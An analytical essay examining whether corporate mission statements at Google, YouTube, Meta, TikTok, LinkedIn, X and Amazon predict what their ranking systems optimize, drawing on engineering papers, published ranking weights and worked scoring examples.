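# Do corporate mission statements predict what deployed AI systems actually optimize?

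## Mission statements and what a ranking system is built to maximize

A mission statement is a company's short public account of its purpose. Large technology companies publish theirs on corporate pages, in recruitment material and in filings to regulators. These companies also run ranking systems, software that chooses which posts, videos, search results, products or advertisements a person sees, and in what order. Engineers build this software around user actions that a computer can count, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, which are together called *engagement*. The question is whether someone can work out from a company's mission what its software maximizes.

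Meta, which owns Instagram, gives its mission as "Build the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible". Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists the significant predictions behind the main Instagram feed, including how likely a person is to swipe through a whole carousel, a post made of several cards side by side. Swiping through a carousel is compatible with human connection, but nobody would have guessed from the mission that Instagram predicts it, at least not without already knowing what sort of product Instagram is.

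As well as a mission, a company usually has a *stated objective* for a particular system, meaning what it publicly says that system is for. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* says that recommended posts are shown higher up if the system predicts they "will provide more value for you". The *revealed objective* is the quantity that the system's builders are maximizing, as shown by its design, internal targets or behaviour. "Value for you" and the probability of a swipe may be closely related, but the wording of the stated objective is not evidence that they are.

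### The missions as specifications

An engineer who had to build a ranking system from one of these missions would look for a quantity to maximize or, failing that, some way to tell a better system from a worse one.

Google has the best-known mission of the group, to "organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful", wording that its *Company Overview* already used in December 2004. Our engineer could count how much of the world's information an index holds and how many people can reach it, but usefulness is harder to measure. In a talk recorded as Stanford eCorner's *Google Mission* (2002), co-founder Larry Page explained the mission as understanding everything in the world and giving people "the right thing", which he conceded Google did not quite do. That is a better specification than the mission because it implies that a query has a right answer, but the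 engineer would still need a way to judge which answer is right. A click, a paid rater's grade and the searcher's own opinion a week later would often differ.

YouTube's mission is "To give everyone a voice and show them the world". Giving everyone a voice is about uploaders, and could be measured by how many of them find any audience. Showing people the world is about viewers, and could be measured by the breadth of what each one watches. A recommender that served viewers a wide range of videos from a few hundred professional channels would score well on breadth but poorly on the number of uploaders who find an audience.

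TikTok's *Setting the record straight* (2020) gives the company's mission as "to inspire creativity and bring joy". The joint venture that files for the app in California repeats it in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). A natural measure of creativity is the number of people who make something after watching. Joy is a state of mind, so an engineer could measure it only through a survey or through behaviour she takes as a sign of it.

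In October 2024, Meta still gave its mission as "Giving people the power to build community and bring the world closer together", which vaguely suggests measuring ties between people. The current mission is partly about building technology, so a company could partly meet it by shipping headsets. Meta also says on the same corporate page that its business model is ads, so that its services can be free, and this is probably a better guide to the software than either mission.

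Of the seven mission statements, LinkedIn's comes closest to a usable specification. In its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), LinkedIn states that its mission is to "connect the world's professionals to make them more productive and ...". The statement specifies a population, a means and an outcome that someone could check against hires, promotions or pay.

X has stated its mission in more than one way. In X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024), the mission is to give everyone "the power to create and share ideas and information" and to express opinions "without barriers". In its general rules, X says its purpose is "to serve the public conversation". Fernández (2026) wrote to a British parliamentary committee on the company's behalf, and that letter, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, connected serving that conversation with helping people find "reliable and credible information".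 Taken literally, "without barriers" might mean not ranking posts at all, since any ranking makes some posts harder to find, whereas a literal commitment to credibility would mean demoting many posts.

In *What we do*, Amazon says it wants to be "Earth's most customer-centric company", and *Who We Are* adds the aims of being Earth's best employer and safest place to work. Amazon says on its recruitment site that its people start with the customer and work backwards. These statements also name no quantity to maximize, but they do set an order of priority. If customers come before sellers and advertisers, a paid listing should not rank above a product that suits the customer better, and few of the other missions rule out anything that specific.

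### How ranking works

A *recommender* picks items for a person who has not asked for anything in particular. Most gather candidates, predict what the user would do with each one, combine the predictions into a score, and sort the candidates by score. Meta (2023) describes these steps for Explore, the part of Instagram where people go to discover something new.

Explore starts from billions of items, too many to examine individually. Several retrieval sources each select a few hundred. Some use simple rules, such as choosing whatever is trending. Others use a pair of neural networks, one that turns a user into a list of numbers and one that does the same for an item. Engineers train the networks to produce similar lists for users and the items they would engage with, so the system can retrieve the items whose lists are closest to the user's. A lightweight model narrows the thousands of candidates,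 and a heavier one takes the best 100 and estimates the probability that this user will click, like, ask to see less, and so on. A formula combines those probabilities into one score per item. The system sorts the items by score, then applies final rules that remove or demote potentially harmful posts and can keep the same author from appearing twice in a row.

The *ranking formula* in the middle is nearly always a weighted sum:

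score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + w₃ × P(action₃) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of an action, and its *weight* w sets how much that action counts. Unwelcome actions get negative weights. X (2026) has published the same formula for its For You feed, with fifteen predicted actions, including likes, replies, reposts, blocks, mutes and reports.

A hypothetical example shows how much a ranking depends on its weights. A like counts 1, a request to see less counts −10, and a reply has one of two different weights.

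| Item | P(like) | P(reply) | P(see less) | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| A stranger's post about a local quarrel | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With the same predictions, the photo ranks above the quarrel when replies have a weight of 5, ties with it at 8, and ranks below it at 15. Someone who sincerely believed in human connection could defend a weight of either 5 or 15, since the photo comes from a friend and replies are people talking to one another.

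Search engines follow similar steps, but they use mostly the query to gather pages, and they mainly predict relevance, meaning whether the person who typed the query would be satisfied with the page. Ad systems include money directly in the formula. A simple one multiplies the advertiser's bid by the predicted probability of a click, so a bid of 50 cents per click with a 5 percent chance of a click (2.5 cents expected) beats a bid of two dollars with a 1 percent chance (2 cents). Real auctions usually add a term for ad quality.

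### Four places where an objective can sit

Ask what Explore maximizes and several answers are defensible, because an objective can sit in more than one place.

A ranking system's objective can be set in the *training label*, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Explore's heavy model learns to predict clicks, likes and similar events. The lightweight model learns to predict whether the heavy model would put an item among its top results, so an outsider who saw only that label couldn't tell what Meta wants from users.

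What a ranking system is built to maximize can be set by the weights in its ranking formula. Meta calls the formula for Instagram's Explore a "value model" and describes it as an approximation of the value each item brings to a user, but also says that tuning the weights lets engineers explore trade-offs between engagement metrics.

The *launch test* is the experiment and metrics a company uses to decide whether to ship a change. In *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*, Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of gathering posts in an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions on live users. They report substantial improvements in member engagement and take the gains among newer members as a sign that good suggestions help retention. Engagement may well help members become, in the mission's words, "productive and successful", but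 it does not by itself mean that they have.

Above all this sits the *company metric*, the top-level number that a company or team tries to raise, such as daily users or revenue.

The metric a model is trained to predict can conflict with the metric a company uses to decide which changes to ship. Imagine a video app whose model learns to predict clicks, in a company that ships changes only if daily users rise. An engineer proposes a change that raises clicks by 4 percent, but after six weeks the test group has 0.3 percent fewer daily users, so the company drops it. Another change lowers clicks by 2 percent but raises daily users by 0.2 percent, so it ships. After fifty decisions like these, someone reading the training code would still correctly report that the model predicts clicks, but the system as a whole has drifted toward whatever brings people back. The drift is slow because the company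 can only choose among changes that engineers think of proposing. Meta describes a similar process for tuning Explore, in which engineers pick a goal metric, set limits on how far other metrics may fall, and let a search procedure try out weights on live traffic, sometimes for more than a month.

In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023), an economist close to the industry, argues that the leaders of social media companies care most about long-run retention, which they measure with numbers like daily active users, and that they value engagement as a means to it. They would give up a good deal of engagement for more retention. Individual teams often get short-term engagement targets anyway, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. He reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds typically show 1 to 9 percent higher long-run daily use than people with unranked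 feeds, and spend 10 to 99 percent more time. He also notes that most publicly traded platforms report only one non-financial metric each quarter, the number of active users, and that he knows of none that reports total engagement.

The experiments are good evidence that ranking by engagement raises retention. They are weaker evidence about what leaders want, and on that question Cunningham relies largely on his own knowledge of the industry. He acknowledges that most changes to a ranking system move engagement and retention in the same direction, so one can't tell which of them drove the decision. Cases where the two move in opposite directions are more informative. When YouTube switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time in 2012, by his account it lost clicks in the short run and gained retention in the long run. He also allows that platforms will trade a little measured retention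 for engagement, because one person's reply gives another person a reason to come back, and an experiment on individual users misses that benefit.

If retention does sit at the top, the weights in the ranking formula follow from it by something close to ordinary regression, and Cunningham writes out the case with two signals. Let e be an item's predicted engagement, q its predicted quality and r its effect on retention, all on a standard scale. Write ρₑ and ρ_q for the correlations of engagement and quality with retention, and γ for the correlation between engagement and quality. The best estimate of r is then

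E[r | e, q] = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × q] / (1 − γ²)

With the invented values ρₑ = 0.3, ρ_q = 0.1 and γ = −0.2, engagement gets a weight of one third and quality a weight of one sixth. A company that cared only about retention would therefore reward quality, and an observer could easily mistake this for devotion to the mission. The calculation needs only the company metric and the data.

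### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Nearly every quantity so far is a *proxy*, a measurable thing that stands in for something hard to measure. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which grew out of a 2020 workshop with researchers, product managers and journalists, traces how recommenders came to depend on proxies. In the 1990s, GroupLens asked readers of online discussions to rate each post with a keystroke, and Netflix later used star ratings. Most people did not bother to rate things, so designers turned to signals that required no effort from users. Early news recommenders treated a story as valuable to the user if the user clicked on its headline, a test that clickbait can pass without being valuable. Instagram makes a similar but subtler substitution. Meta says it predicts how likely a person is to "enjoy" a post, using signals that include likes, comments, reshares and time spent.

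A proxy can be a good measure until somebody optimizes it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Partnership on AI says that using a metric as a goal changes what the metric means. Selection is part of the reason. Clicks may track value fairly well across ten thousand headlines, but the ten with the most clicks will include many that drew more clicks than their value would predict.

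People also respond, as Cunningham shows in a model with two kinds of publisher. Honest publishers run the most tempting headlines that are true, while dishonest ones run the most tempting they can invent. Readers can't tell which headlines are false, so they discount all tempting ones. If s is what a reader gains from clicking an honest headline, then in equilibrium every headline with s below some threshold κ is honest. Above κ, if both kinds of publisher run equal numbers of headlines, the honest share is κ/s, so a headline twice as tempting as the threshold is honest half the time. Clicks level off above κ because the extra temptation and the extra doubt cancel out, but they are still higher than below it. A system that sorts by clicks will therefore rank headlines above the threshold highest, and all the false headlines are in that range.

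Platforms do correct their proxies. Cunningham writes that they often add measures of quality to the ranking because low-quality content typically hurts retention. Reducing what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics, often lowers retention, but platforms do it anyway. By his estimate, they often spend around 5 percent of their total costs on moderation, although the effect of sensitive content on retention is typically nearer 0.1 percent or less. The motives he gives range from a feeling of moral duty to pressure from advertisers, app stores and regulators. So even on his account, the revealed objective must include more than daily users. But platforms close gaps between a proxy and a company metric because doing so benefits the business, and they have no comparable incentive to close a gap between a proxy and the mission.

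A proxy also depends on whose values it represents. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain from values to goals to measures that differs for each party. In the paper's hypothetical music service, listeners want enjoyment, wellbeing and personal development, while the company wants money and loyal customers and measures revenue and retention. The paper quotes a rare admission from Spotify that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, "may influence our recommendations". Mission statements are mostly about the people served, so a reader who starts from one will tend to overlook the company's own goals.

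### What it would mean for a mission to predict an objective

A mission statement predicts a system's objective if it lets a reader tell which of several plausible objectives the system has. Compatibility is a much weaker condition. TikTok's mission to "bring joy" is compatible with maximizing the share of videos that people finish, the number of people who post their own videos, or the number who report in a survey that they feel better. Each objective would produce a different app, and somebody could have explained afterwards how any of them followed from the mission. Such an explanation is therefore very weak evidence that the mission predicts the objective.

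The comparison also needs a baseline. One reader could try to identify a system's objective from the company's mission and a list of candidates (watch time, replies, purchases, hires, survey answers, daily users). A second reader would get the same list but only the type of product, such as "short-video app" or "online shop". The second reader will do quite well, because shops count purchases regardless of what their founders believe. The mission is predictive only to the extent that the first reader does better, and that difference can in principle be quantified.

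Changes over time make the test harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observes that platforms tend to change the weights in their formulas frequently, and Twitter had already updated its published file once when that analysis appeared. Google's mission has kept the same wording for more than twenty years, so it can't be used to predict which way a weight will move next. Meta's mission did change after October 2024, and if missions predict objectives, something in its ranking systems should have changed too.

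A mission might also predict well at one of the four places and badly at the others. It seems most likely to predict the company metric, since the same executives are responsible for both, and least likely to predict the training label. Yet if Cunningham is right, the company metric is much the same across social platforms whose missions have little in common, and Partnership on AI reports that engagement dominates recommendation even at public-interest news organizations like the BBC. A mission would then only help rule things out. Someone who has read Amazon's mission can't tell what its product search maximizes, but would be surprised to find a formula that lets a seller pay to have a product ranked above one the customer would have preferred.

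## What companies' engineering papers and announcements say they train on

Engineers at the large platforms write papers about their ranking systems, usually for academic conferences, and the companies announce bigger changes on their blogs. Authors usually name the training labels, because other engineers would struggle to follow a paper about a recommender without knowing what the model predicts. Readers don't need the weights or an explanation of how the company judges the results of launch tests, and spammers could exploit either. YouTube, which Google owns, has published enough since 2012 for outsiders to trace several changes in one recommender's training target.

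### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

When YouTube started building recommendations in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, according to a 2021 YouTube post. By early 2012 it was choosing related and recommended videos by how many clicks they got. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, posted that March, compares this to suggesting a TV show because many people flipped to it briefly while channel surfing. YouTube announced that it would rely more on time watched, and in October it began extending the change to its search results.

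A system that ranks videos by clicks can count a click as a success even when the video isn't what the viewer wanted. The 2021 post gives the example of someone who wants footage of a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on promising thumbnails and finding a fan talking about the match. When YouTube added watch time to its ranking, views immediately fell by 20 percent, but it kept the change, so it can't have wanted clicks for their own sake.

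What YouTube wanted instead is harder to establish. In another post from 2012, YouTube told creators that people who watch more are happier with what they find, and that more watching gives its partners more chances to earn revenue. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find the same two explanations in the academic literature. The revenue argument there is that longer sessions lead to advertising impressions more directly than clicks do. Both reasons favoured the same change, so we can't tell from the change which mattered more.

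Later in 2012 a YouTube executive, Shishir Mehrotra, set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, which made watch time the company metric. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, which summarizes the investor John Doerr's account, calls the number largely arbitrary and describes it as a tenfold increase. YouTube's own figure for 2012, over 4 billion hours a month, implies an increase of at most seven and a half times. Doerr told an interviewer for ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, that the goal was "not revenues, not ads". The goal's wording mentions neither, but YouTube depends on advertising, and more viewing gives it more time to show ads. YouTube reached the goal in 2016, according to Google (2017).

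Nobody could have inferred YouTube's goal of a billion hours of watch time a day from its mission to "give everyone a voice and show them the world", but someone who knew only that it was a free video site with ads would probably have guessed watch time within two or three tries.

### How a model learns to predict watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a recommender with two neural networks, one that gathers candidate videos and one that ranks them by expected watch time. The engineers trained the ranking network to predict watch time using a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a click.

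In ordinary logistic regression every impression (one video shown to one person) counts equally, and the model learns the odds of a click, meaning clicked impressions divided by unclicked ones. YouTube's engineers made each clicked impression count in proportion to the time the person then spent watching, while an unclicked one still counted once. Suppose some type of video gets N impressions and k clicks, and the people who click watch for T₁, T₂, … Tₖ minutes. The model then learns

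odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The numerator is total watch time. The engineers want the average watch time per impression, which is total watch time divided by N. The denominator here is N − k, which is close to N as long as few people click. With 1,000 impressions, 20 clicks and 5 minutes per click, the model learns 100/980, or 0.102 minutes, and the true average is 0.100.

Suppose 10 percent of people click on a misleading thumbnail and watch for one minute, while 4 percent click on real match footage and watch for five. The thumbnail averages 0.1 minutes of watch time per impression and the footage averages 0.2. A model that predicts clicks would rank the thumbnail higher, while YouTube's model, which predicts watch time, would rank the footage higher. The approximation overstates watch time for videos that many people click, by about 2 percent when one impression in fifty gets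 a click and by 11 percent when one in ten does. The new label therefore still slightly favors videos that get more clicks, probably unintentionally.

Covington and Adams say the final ranking objective is generally a simple function of expected watch time, and that the team kept tuning this objective based on live A/B test results. They give no rule for cases where the metrics in those tests disagree.

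The label also differs from what YouTube had told creators. In 2012 YouTube said it was optimizing for how a video contributes to a longer viewing session, including whatever the person watched afterwards. The 2016 label covers only the time spent on the clicked video, so a short video that led someone to watch three more would get no credit for them. YouTube may have dropped the session goal by 2016 or kept it in the launch tests, and an outsider can't tell which from the training label alone.

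### Adding satisfaction

According to a spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019), YouTube changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly through viewer surveys. The paper on predicting watch time was published the same year, so some of it may have been out of date almost as soon as it came out.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a later YouTube ranking model with two groups of labels. The engagement labels are behaviours such as clicks and time spent watching, and the satisfaction labels include likes, dismissals and ratings. The model predicts all of these for each of a few hundred candidate videos. A formula then multiplies the predictions together, with a weight for each, where most platforms would add them. The engineers tuned the weights by hand for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction,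 but don't say how much of one they would give up for the other. The paper also omits the weights, which would show how many minutes of watching make up for a dismissal.

The engineers also corrected for the effect of a video's position on clicks. People click on the top video in a list partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on those clicks will tend to recommend whatever the previous model recommended. The engineers added a small side network that takes a video's position as input and learns how much it affects clicks, so the main network learns the part that depends on the viewer and the video. This makes clicks a better measure of what people want to click on. Kumthekar and colleagues acknowledge that a person can click on a video and end up not liking it, and the correction does not address that problem.

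YouTube uses surveys to avoid counting time that viewers regret. In the 2021 post, it describes asking viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counting only time spent on videos rated four or five, which it calls "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube uses a model to predict how they would have answered and checks the predictions against some real answers held back from the training data.

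How much difference the surveys make depends on how people answer them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. Several participants said it was hard to get anyone to answer anything other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If YouTube's viewers answer like that, valued watch time excludes only a little of ordinary watch time. YouTube has also run a survey with options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which suggests that it knew about the problem. One platform at the workshop reported that its predicted survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real ones, so they accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. Such predictions are very weak for any one person and video, but they can still shift averages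 when a system applies them billions of times.

### The reward YouTube doesn't define

More recently, YouTube has used software that learns how to combine predictions of short-term behaviour into a list of recommendations. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Learned Ranking Function* that this list "directly optimizes for long-term user satisfaction". That is a stated objective, and how close it comes to the revealed objective depends on how YouTube measures satisfaction.

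*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) is a newer account from YouTube's engineers. A large model predicts clicks, saves, dismissals and other responses, and a decision policy uses the predictions to choose an action, such as whether to send someone a notification. The engineers train the policy by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns to choose the actions that earn the highest numerical reward. The reward determines how much a save is worth compared with a click. The engineers discuss the predictions at length but don't define the reward, writing only that the policy "maximizes a reward objective".

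They do report results from live tests. They propose having the model predict pairs of actions as well as single ones, for example whether someone will both save and share a video. In notifications, the change raised daily active users by 0.17 percent and valued watch time by 0.19 percent, while YouTube sent 7.2 percent fewer notifications and opt-outs fell by about 1 percent. On the homepage, the first round of additions raised valued watch time by 0.05 percent and cut impressions of low-quality videos by 0.24 percent.

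The measure that YouTube described to the public in 2021 was still among its engineers' test metrics five years later, which would be unlikely if it existed only for public relations. This is about as good a match between a stated objective and a launch test as a company's own publications can offer. The evidence is still partial, because Zhang and colleagues selected the metrics to show gains in both engagement and satisfaction, and they warn that the metrics may be proprietary variants of what their names suggest.

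None of the labels YouTube's engineers name in these papers measures how many uploaders find an audience or how wide a range of videos a viewer sees, the two measures one would expect from the mission.

### Labels at other companies

Meta has published more about its surveys than about its ranking weights. Cunningham and colleagues report that Instagram predicts whether a person would find a reel entertaining or funny, and that Facebook has predicted whether people would call a post "worth your time". Facebook has also had professional raters score content on whether it informs, connects or entertains. The "connects" rating is one of the few published signals worded like a mission statement.

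LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in ranking. A reader might well have guessed this from LinkedIn's mission to make professionals "more productive and successful", but might also have guessed it just from knowing that LinkedIn is a professional network. The example is therefore weak evidence that mission statements predict what systems optimize.

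In their paper on PinnerFormer, Pinterest's engineers describe training the model to predict what a person will engage with over the following two weeks, for instance by saving an image. This is a longer horizon than the next click, but the label is still engagement. ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, has published a paper on Monolith, a system that keeps updating recommendation models from a stream of user actions such as clicks and likes. Most of the paper is about storing and refreshing enormous tables of numbers, and it contains almost nothing about how much value ByteDance places on a like.

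### New architectures and old labels

Since 2025, companies have been rebuilding recommenders around language models and the methods used to train them. Some are *generative recommenders*, which produce the next item's identifier piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. Older systems score a list of candidates instead. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker the company built on top of a language model.

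OneRec, a generative recommender from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, has a new architecture but is trained on targets an engineer would have recognized ten years ago. It learns from a reward model that predicts how long a session will last and the chances of a view, a like and a follow.

*SaFRO* (2026), on search for short videos, rewards satisfaction but infers it largely from continued engagement. It rejects clicks as superficial and retention as too noisy and slow, and instead constructs a satisfaction score for each search from the user's behaviour. If the user rewrites the query, the score is zero, reasonably assuming that the results failed, but this rule misses dissatisfied users who simply give up. In training, it places more confidence in an example if the user goes on to click on more videos and play more of them at length.

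Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025), who work at the free, ad-supported streaming service Tubi, are more direct about money in *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*. They argue that a video service should predict watch time because clicks don't capture the business's goal. They write that watch time helps users find their "true interests" and that more of it leads to more revenue. YouTube gave creators much the same two reasons in 2012. Most impressions lead to no viewing, so the Tubi method uses a statistical distribution that allows for many exact zeros alongside a range of positive amounts. YouTube's engineers had solved the same problem with odds in 2016.

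*Balancing Semantic Relevance and Engagement in Related Video Recommendations* (2025) describes a model that learns whether the same people engage with two videos and whether the videos have similar content. The content label doesn't come from user behaviour, so the model can connect two videos on the same subject even if few people have watched both.

### Signals other than engagement

Most platforms also rank by quality, and doing so has reduced engagement, which is the best reply to the charge that they maximize only attention. An item's *quality score* is the same for every viewer. Google has paid raters to judge search results against written guidelines, and YouTube predicts whether a video is authoritative or is what it calls "sensationalistic tabloid content". Facebook has looked at how much ordinary traffic a website gets, among other measures.

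Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments in which ranking for quality reduced engagement at first but increased it later. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it exceeded the comparison group's. In its 2021 post, YouTube reported the eventual gain but not the initial drop.

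A launch test typically runs for one or two weeks, so a company that shipped whatever won would have rejected YouTube's change and removed Facebook's quality terms. Some companies also judge a team's work over six to twelve months against a group of users who never received the new features, but that is still shorter than the two years in Facebook's case. Facebook needed patience, or some reason other than the test results, to keep the quality terms, so these companies do not maximize only clicks or minutes.

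However, a company that cared only about retention would have made the same choices. YouTube's treatment of what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories that don't quite break its rules, looks like a better test. YouTube concedes that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it demotes them anyway, overruling its own surveys. After the demotions began in 2019, US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to fell by 70 percent. But YouTube adds that many advertisers avoid such videos and that "Responsibility is good for business", so commercial motives could also explain the policy. The mission would have misled anyone trying to predict it, since a company that promises to "give everyone a voice" doesn't sound like one that would demote videos its rules allow.

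Companies disagree about how much engagement they lose by demoting borderline content. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average, and points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than other videos about the shape of the Earth. Both could be right, because average engagement across all uploads is a poor guide to engagement with the few items a recommender ranks highest.

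The case for surveys is weaker than the case for quality scores. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook reduced views of misinformation by 12 percent by adding predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. They also note that a company can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a demotion it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have said this is how the company came to ask whether a post was "good for the world".

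Questions about a person's life or overall experience come closest to the language of mission statements, but they are the hardest to use. Most ranking changes don't affect people's satisfaction with a platform enough for a test to detect. Even large changes have typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. These results don't prove that feeds have no effect on wellbeing, because experiments on individual users miss changes that affect everyone at once. But an engineer who wanted to ship whatever brought the most joy usually couldn't identify it from a two-week test, though she could use the same test to measure clicks very precisely. The platforms had more success with narrow aims. One participant said it was possible to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but quite difficult to raise their general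 wellbeing.

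## Published ranking code and disclosures required by law

Engineers' papers usually name the actions a model predicts but leave out how much each one counts. X is the one large platform whose ranking weights are public. X, then called Twitter, released part of its code in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, and published a much fuller version on August 13, 2026. European Union law also requires every very large platform to disclose some information about its ranking, but far less than X has volunteered.

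### What X says its feed is for

X says its purpose is "to serve the public conversation", wording it inherited from Twitter. Musk gave a more specific goal in January 2025, when he wrote that X aimed to maximize "unregretted user-seconds". He complained that negative posts were increasing the time people spent on X but not the time they were glad to have spent.

Musk's is good for a stated objective, because it has a unit, seconds, and excludes time that people later regret. An engineer could predict how long someone will look at a post and leave out the seconds that person would regret. She would need some measure of regret, probably a survey like the one behind YouTube's valued watch time. If her aim were "the public conversation", she would be more likely to predict replies. Posts would often rank differently under the two aims, since a long argument with a stranger produces many replies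 but perhaps also a lot of regret.

### The weights in 2023 and 2026

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight on August 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | about 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | none published | about 20 |
| Report | −369 | about −234 |

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights for likes, reposts and replies, and confirms the later cut in the reply weight. *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the 2023 weight for reports and a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. That article attributes the numbers to a leaked file, but Bekavac and Mayer (2026) trace the engagement weights to a public README, the explanatory text that accompanies a code repository. The August 2026 weights for positive actions come from *X algorithm insights highlight key posting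 strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), which summarizes Business Insider's reading of the code. The report weight for that month comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the repository.

A reader who took "the public conversation" in X's purpose statement seriously would have expected a reply to count for more than a like, and in both years it did. The 2023 formula rewarded conversation about as directly as a formula can, giving 75 points to a reply that the post's author engaged with. The purpose statement deserves some credit for this prediction, although a reader who knew only that people on X answer each other's posts in public might have made the same one. Neither reader would have predicted that X would cut the reply weight by more than 60 percent, or that copying a link would end up with four times the weight of a reply.

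The August formula also includes user-seconds. Each predicted second of looking at a post adds 0.004, so 125 seconds match the weight on a like. Shorter viewing times can still matter because the predicted probability of a like is usually small. If the model outputs plain seconds, ten of them add 0.04, as much as an 8 percent chance of a like.

The "unregretted" part is harder to find. The formula captures regret strong enough to make someone act, because mutes, blocks, reports and taps on "not interested" all subtract points. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the heavy penalty for negative feedback in the 2023 formula because it let people improve their feeds by flagging what they didn't want. But someone who quietly regrets an hour of scrolling presses none of these buttons. The August code also reserves a slot in the feed for an occasional survey, and X could use the answers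 in its launch tests, which are not part of the code.

### Two posts under both sets of weights

This example scores two posts on likes, replies and reports alone. Post A has a 0.10 probability of a like, 0.01 of a reply and 0.0001 of a report. Post B, which is more contentious, has probabilities of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.0005.

| | Likes add | Replies add | Reports add | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, 2023 weights | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.135 | 0.0001 × −369 = −0.0369 | 0.148 |
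| Post B, 2023 weights | 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 | 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.405 | 0.0005 × −369 = −0.1845 | 0.236 |
| Post A, 2026 weights | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 0.0001 × −234 = −0.0234 | 0.077 |
| Post B, 2026 weights | 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 | 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 | 0.0005 × −234 = −0.117 | 0.048 |

Post B scores higher under the 2023 weights, and post A scores higher under the 2026 weights. The cut in the reply weight caused the reversal. On its own, the lighter penalty for reports would have widened B's lead. With the report weight at −234, the two posts tie when the reply weight is about 6.4.

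An exception in X's August code reverses the order again. When the viewer and the author follow each other, the code adds 15 to the reply weight on the author's original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. If both posts came from such authors, B would win by 0.498 to 0.227. Quadrupling the reply weight for mutual followers could be said to serve conversation between those users more than public conversation.

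### What a weight can show

The weights in X's ranking code multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of actions already taken, so the formula does not subtract 234 points each time somebody reports a post. In the example, the predicted chance of a report lowers post A's score by 0.0234 points, about as much as a 5 percent chance of a like would raise it. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code now includes a long comment explaining why this is wrong. Coordinated reports could still hurt a post in other ways, such as through moderation or the data on which X trains its model.

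Rare actions need large weights to affect a score. Twitter explained in its 2023 README that engineers had originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, and had since adjusted them to improve "platform metrics". The weights are therefore weaker evidence of what Twitter valued than they appear. Twitter may have given a reply 27 times the weight of a like because it valued conversation, or because people like posts far more often than they reply. Under the 2026 weights, likes and replies each add 0.05 to post A's score, even though a reply has ten times the weight of a like.

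Changes in a weight are better evidence, since the relative frequency of likes and replies probably doesn't change very quickly. But X replaced its prediction model between the two releases, and the new model's predictions may be higher or lower than the old one's. Most importantly, Twitter did not say in the README which platform metrics it was trying to improve when it chose the weights.

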